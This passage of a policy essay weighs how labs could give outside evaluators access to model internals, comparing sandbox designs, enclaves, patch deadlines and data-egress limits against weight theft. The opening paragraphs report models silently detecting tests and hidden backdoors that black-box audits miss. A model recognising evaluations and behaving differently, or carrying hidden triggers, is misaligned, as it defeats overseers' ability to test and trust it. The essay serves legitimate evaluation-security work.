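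A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning. An evaluator who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of these signs. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Tlaie and Farrell likewise argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks.

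Apollo carries out evaluations of this kind, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic produced the Mythos figures by studying its own model, which shows that a lab can do white-box work without giving outsiders access, but the public then has to trust the lab's account of the results. Apollo proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own tests relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

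White-box access to a finished model would not satisfy evaluators either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and that tests of the final version could not have caught it. A remote service for computations on activations would supplement embedded assessments but couldn't replace them.

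The argument against deeper access is that a lab can't recall stolen weights, although it can close an account, replace a leaked password and repair an interpreter within hours. An audit refused this year, by contrast, can often take place next year with better security, unless the model does serious harm in the meantime.

Charnock and colleagues think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably contain the risk, and that the benefits of access might outweigh it. The models that most need a thorough audit are also the ones whose theft would do the most damage, so a model's power is a reason both to allow deeper access and to restrict it. The two sides differ on how often a deeper audit would find something that changes a lab's decision, and there is almost no evidence on that yet because so few have been done.

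A lab can avoid part of the dilemma by offering an older or smaller model. For its trial, Google used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model that had been on sale for about a year. Research on new methods can often use such a model, whose theft would do less harm, but an audit of a new release has to use the new model.

Even a perfect sandbox does not limit what someone can learn from the permitted outputs. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities alone can be enough to work out details of a model's architecture.

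### Five designs and what one failure exposes

A lab that wants to offer some access to internals can build the service in at least five ways.

| Design | Research it permits | Boundary it relies on | What one failure could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calls, no user code | Whatever the lab has written a call for | The code behind each call | The weights, since that code runs beside them |
| Whitelist of operations | Most experiments that read, combine or change activations | The interpreter and the tensor library | The weights and other users' work |
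| Restricted Python | Almost any experiment | The whole Python interpreter | Everything the server process can reach |
| Full code in a separate virtual machine | Any analysis of what the model server sends | The hypervisor, and the calls to the model server | The machine running the researcher's code, or the weights if a call fails |
| Enclave or clean room | Whatever computation both sides approve | The processor's encryption and all the software inside | The secrets of both sides |

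Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025 for fine-tuning open models, is an example of the first design. The researcher's program runs on their own computer and sends requests to the service through a few functions, so the service receives data and settings but no program. The main functions calculate gradients for a batch of text, update the weights, generate text and save the result.

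This permits more than one might expect. Suppose a researcher wants to train a model with a new loss function L, which is a formula for how badly the model is doing. Let pᵢ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the i-th word of a text, and let θ stand for the weights. If L depends only on these pᵢ, training requires the gradient

∂L/∂θ = Σ cᵢ × ∂pᵢ/∂θ, where cᵢ = ∂L/∂pᵢ.

The researcher can calculate every cᵢ on their own computer, because it depends only on the pᵢ that the service has already returned. The service then needs only the list of cᵢ to finish the calculation. Tinker supports custom loss functions in roughly this way, which requires an extra pass through the model. Training with one's own loss function is an AL3 feature in the taxonomy, but a service can offer it without running any of the researcher's code.

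A lab could support the Rapinoe experiment by adding just two calls, one that returns a layer's activations and one that replaces them. These calls would still run the kind of tensor code for which TensorFlow's developers published about 400 advisories, but less can go wrong with a short list of calls and strict limits on the size of every input. Tinker has been public for about 14 months, which is too short a time to measure how much less. By the rule of three, even a record with no boundary failures would be compatible with a rate of up to 2.6 a year.

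A whitelist like NNsight's original one lets researchers combine operations without a round trip for each step. The starting estimate of one to three boundary failures a year is based on this design.

Restricted Python has the worst record for what it offers. The developers of n8n and Grist, two products that Cyera tested, eventually moved Python elsewhere. A lab whose researchers need ordinary Python would do better to run it unrestricted in a virtual machine from the start.

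Hypervisors have failed too, but escapes from them seem to be expensive, and a lab could use Firecracker or gVisor to give untrusted code less to attack. The most important choice is where to run the virtual machine. If it also contains the model, the researcher's code doesn't need to escape to reach the weights. If it runs on a different computer in the same building, the researcher can run any program there, and the program can request activations from the model server through a few fixed calls.

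The delay would be small. Llama 3.1 405B represents each word at each of its 126 layers with 16,384 numbers, which take up about 33 kilobytes. One layer's activations for a 1,000-word prompt therefore take up about 33 megabytes, which a data centre connection of 100 gigabits a second can carry in about 3 milliseconds. This arrangement keeps the researcher's program, and the whole of Python, off the machine that holds the weights, but it does not protect the weights from a flaw in the calls themselves.

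### Enclaves and clean rooms

An enclave addresses a different problem, which is how two parties can use a computer that neither fully trusts the other to run. Trask and colleagues explain that the enclave calculates a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. Each side compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects before it sends any secrets. In the Gemini trial, outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint report, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends.

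*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes using enclaves to give evaluators access to a model's internals. Evaluators would receive selected signals through a standard interface, without the raw parameters, and a controlled exit would limit what leaves the enclave. The paper rates the enclave hardware as ready for production, but the interface still has to be built. It also says providers "will not grant such access" without protections of this kind. Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI suggests that providers sometimes will, at least to a partner on the provider's own premises.

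Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has since tried a version of the missing interface with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies a model's activations as it runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the slowdown in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave hosting that Pour Demain used.

| Set-up | Time outside an enclave | Time inside an enclave | Added by the enclave |
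|---|---|---|---|
| Model running normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Model with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The vllm-lens tool slows a model much more than the enclave does. Software for running models normally records the series of instructions for the graphics processor once and replays it for each new word. A replay skips the Python code that copies out the activations, so vllm-lens has to turn replaying off, which makes the model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave. Adding the enclave makes it nearly five times slower in total. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that leaving replay on for the layers nobody is studying would recover some of the speed. For GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, the enclave added a slowdown of 33% with the tool and about 7% without it.

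In 2025 several research teams showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of widely used confidential-computing hardware. Such attacks are a smaller risk to a lab that keeps its model in its own guarded building than to one that sends its weights to another organization's building. But a lab that keeps its model in-house also has less need of an enclave to protect the weights, since it already trusts the machine's operator. The evaluator gains more from the enclave than the lab does, because it can keep the test questions hidden from the lab.

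### Planning for the sandbox to fail

Cloudflare runs many customers' programs side by side in V8. Giving each customer a separate process would be safer but use far more memory, so the company built its service on the assumption that V8 will sometimes fail.

The process that runs V8 has no direct access to files or the network and must go through other programs, which check its requests. Cloudflare groups customers by how much it trusts them, so a stranger with a free account doesn't share a process with a large business. It can also move a program that behaves suspiciously into its own process. The clock that programs can read stops while they compute, which makes timing attacks harder. Cloudflare keeps the code customers upload, so an attacker who uses an unknown flaw leaves a copy of the attack. When V8's developers publish a fix, Cloudflare aims to have it running within 24 hours.

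A deadline for installing fixes matters because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. If a component has 2.2 boundary failures a year and the operator takes 30 days to install each fix, the service runs with a publicly known flaw for about 66 days a year. A one-day deadline cuts that to about two days. A lab would need such deadlines for the Linux kernel, the hypervisor and PyTorch, whose fixes are public. Unlike a browser maker, a lab can also switch the service off until a fix is ready, and researchers can usually wait a day.

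A lab could put the interpreter and the weights on separate computers, so that one flaw is less likely to defeat two boundaries. The process that holds the weights should run only the lab's code, accept only arrays of a declared size, and have no internet connection.

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, copying the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than two years. A less precise copy a quarter of the size would still take nearly seven months, giving the lab many chances to notice. The limit has to be enforced on a separate machine, because an attacker who controls the interpreter could turn off a limit inside it.

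A limit on outgoing data also hinders research. The activations of all 126 layers for a single 1,000-word prompt take up about 4 gigabytes, so researchers can't download them all for analysis. They have to reduce them to a few numbers first, which requires running their code on the lab's side. A tight limit therefore makes a good sandbox more necessary. If the limit were generous, the lab could offer only fixed calls and run no user code.

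A lab could also offer different designs to vetted and unvetted users. Anyone with an account might get fixed calls on an older model, while approved researchers get a virtual machine and a newer model. OpenAI already has a vetting procedure, which it uses to screen Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest.

Before admitting anyone, the lab should have outsiders attack the service. It could set up a copy with an open model and a decoy file in place of the secret weights, and pay anyone who reads the file. The reward would have to be close to what others pay for an escape, probably nearer to the $250,000 that Google offers for KVM than to the $10,000 it offers for V8. The lab could also pay a few teams by the hour and publish the hours along with the results. If they spend 2,000 hours and find nothing, then by the rule of three the failure rate of the lab's own interpreter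 is probably below 3 in 2,000 hours, or about one for every 670 hours of expert attack.
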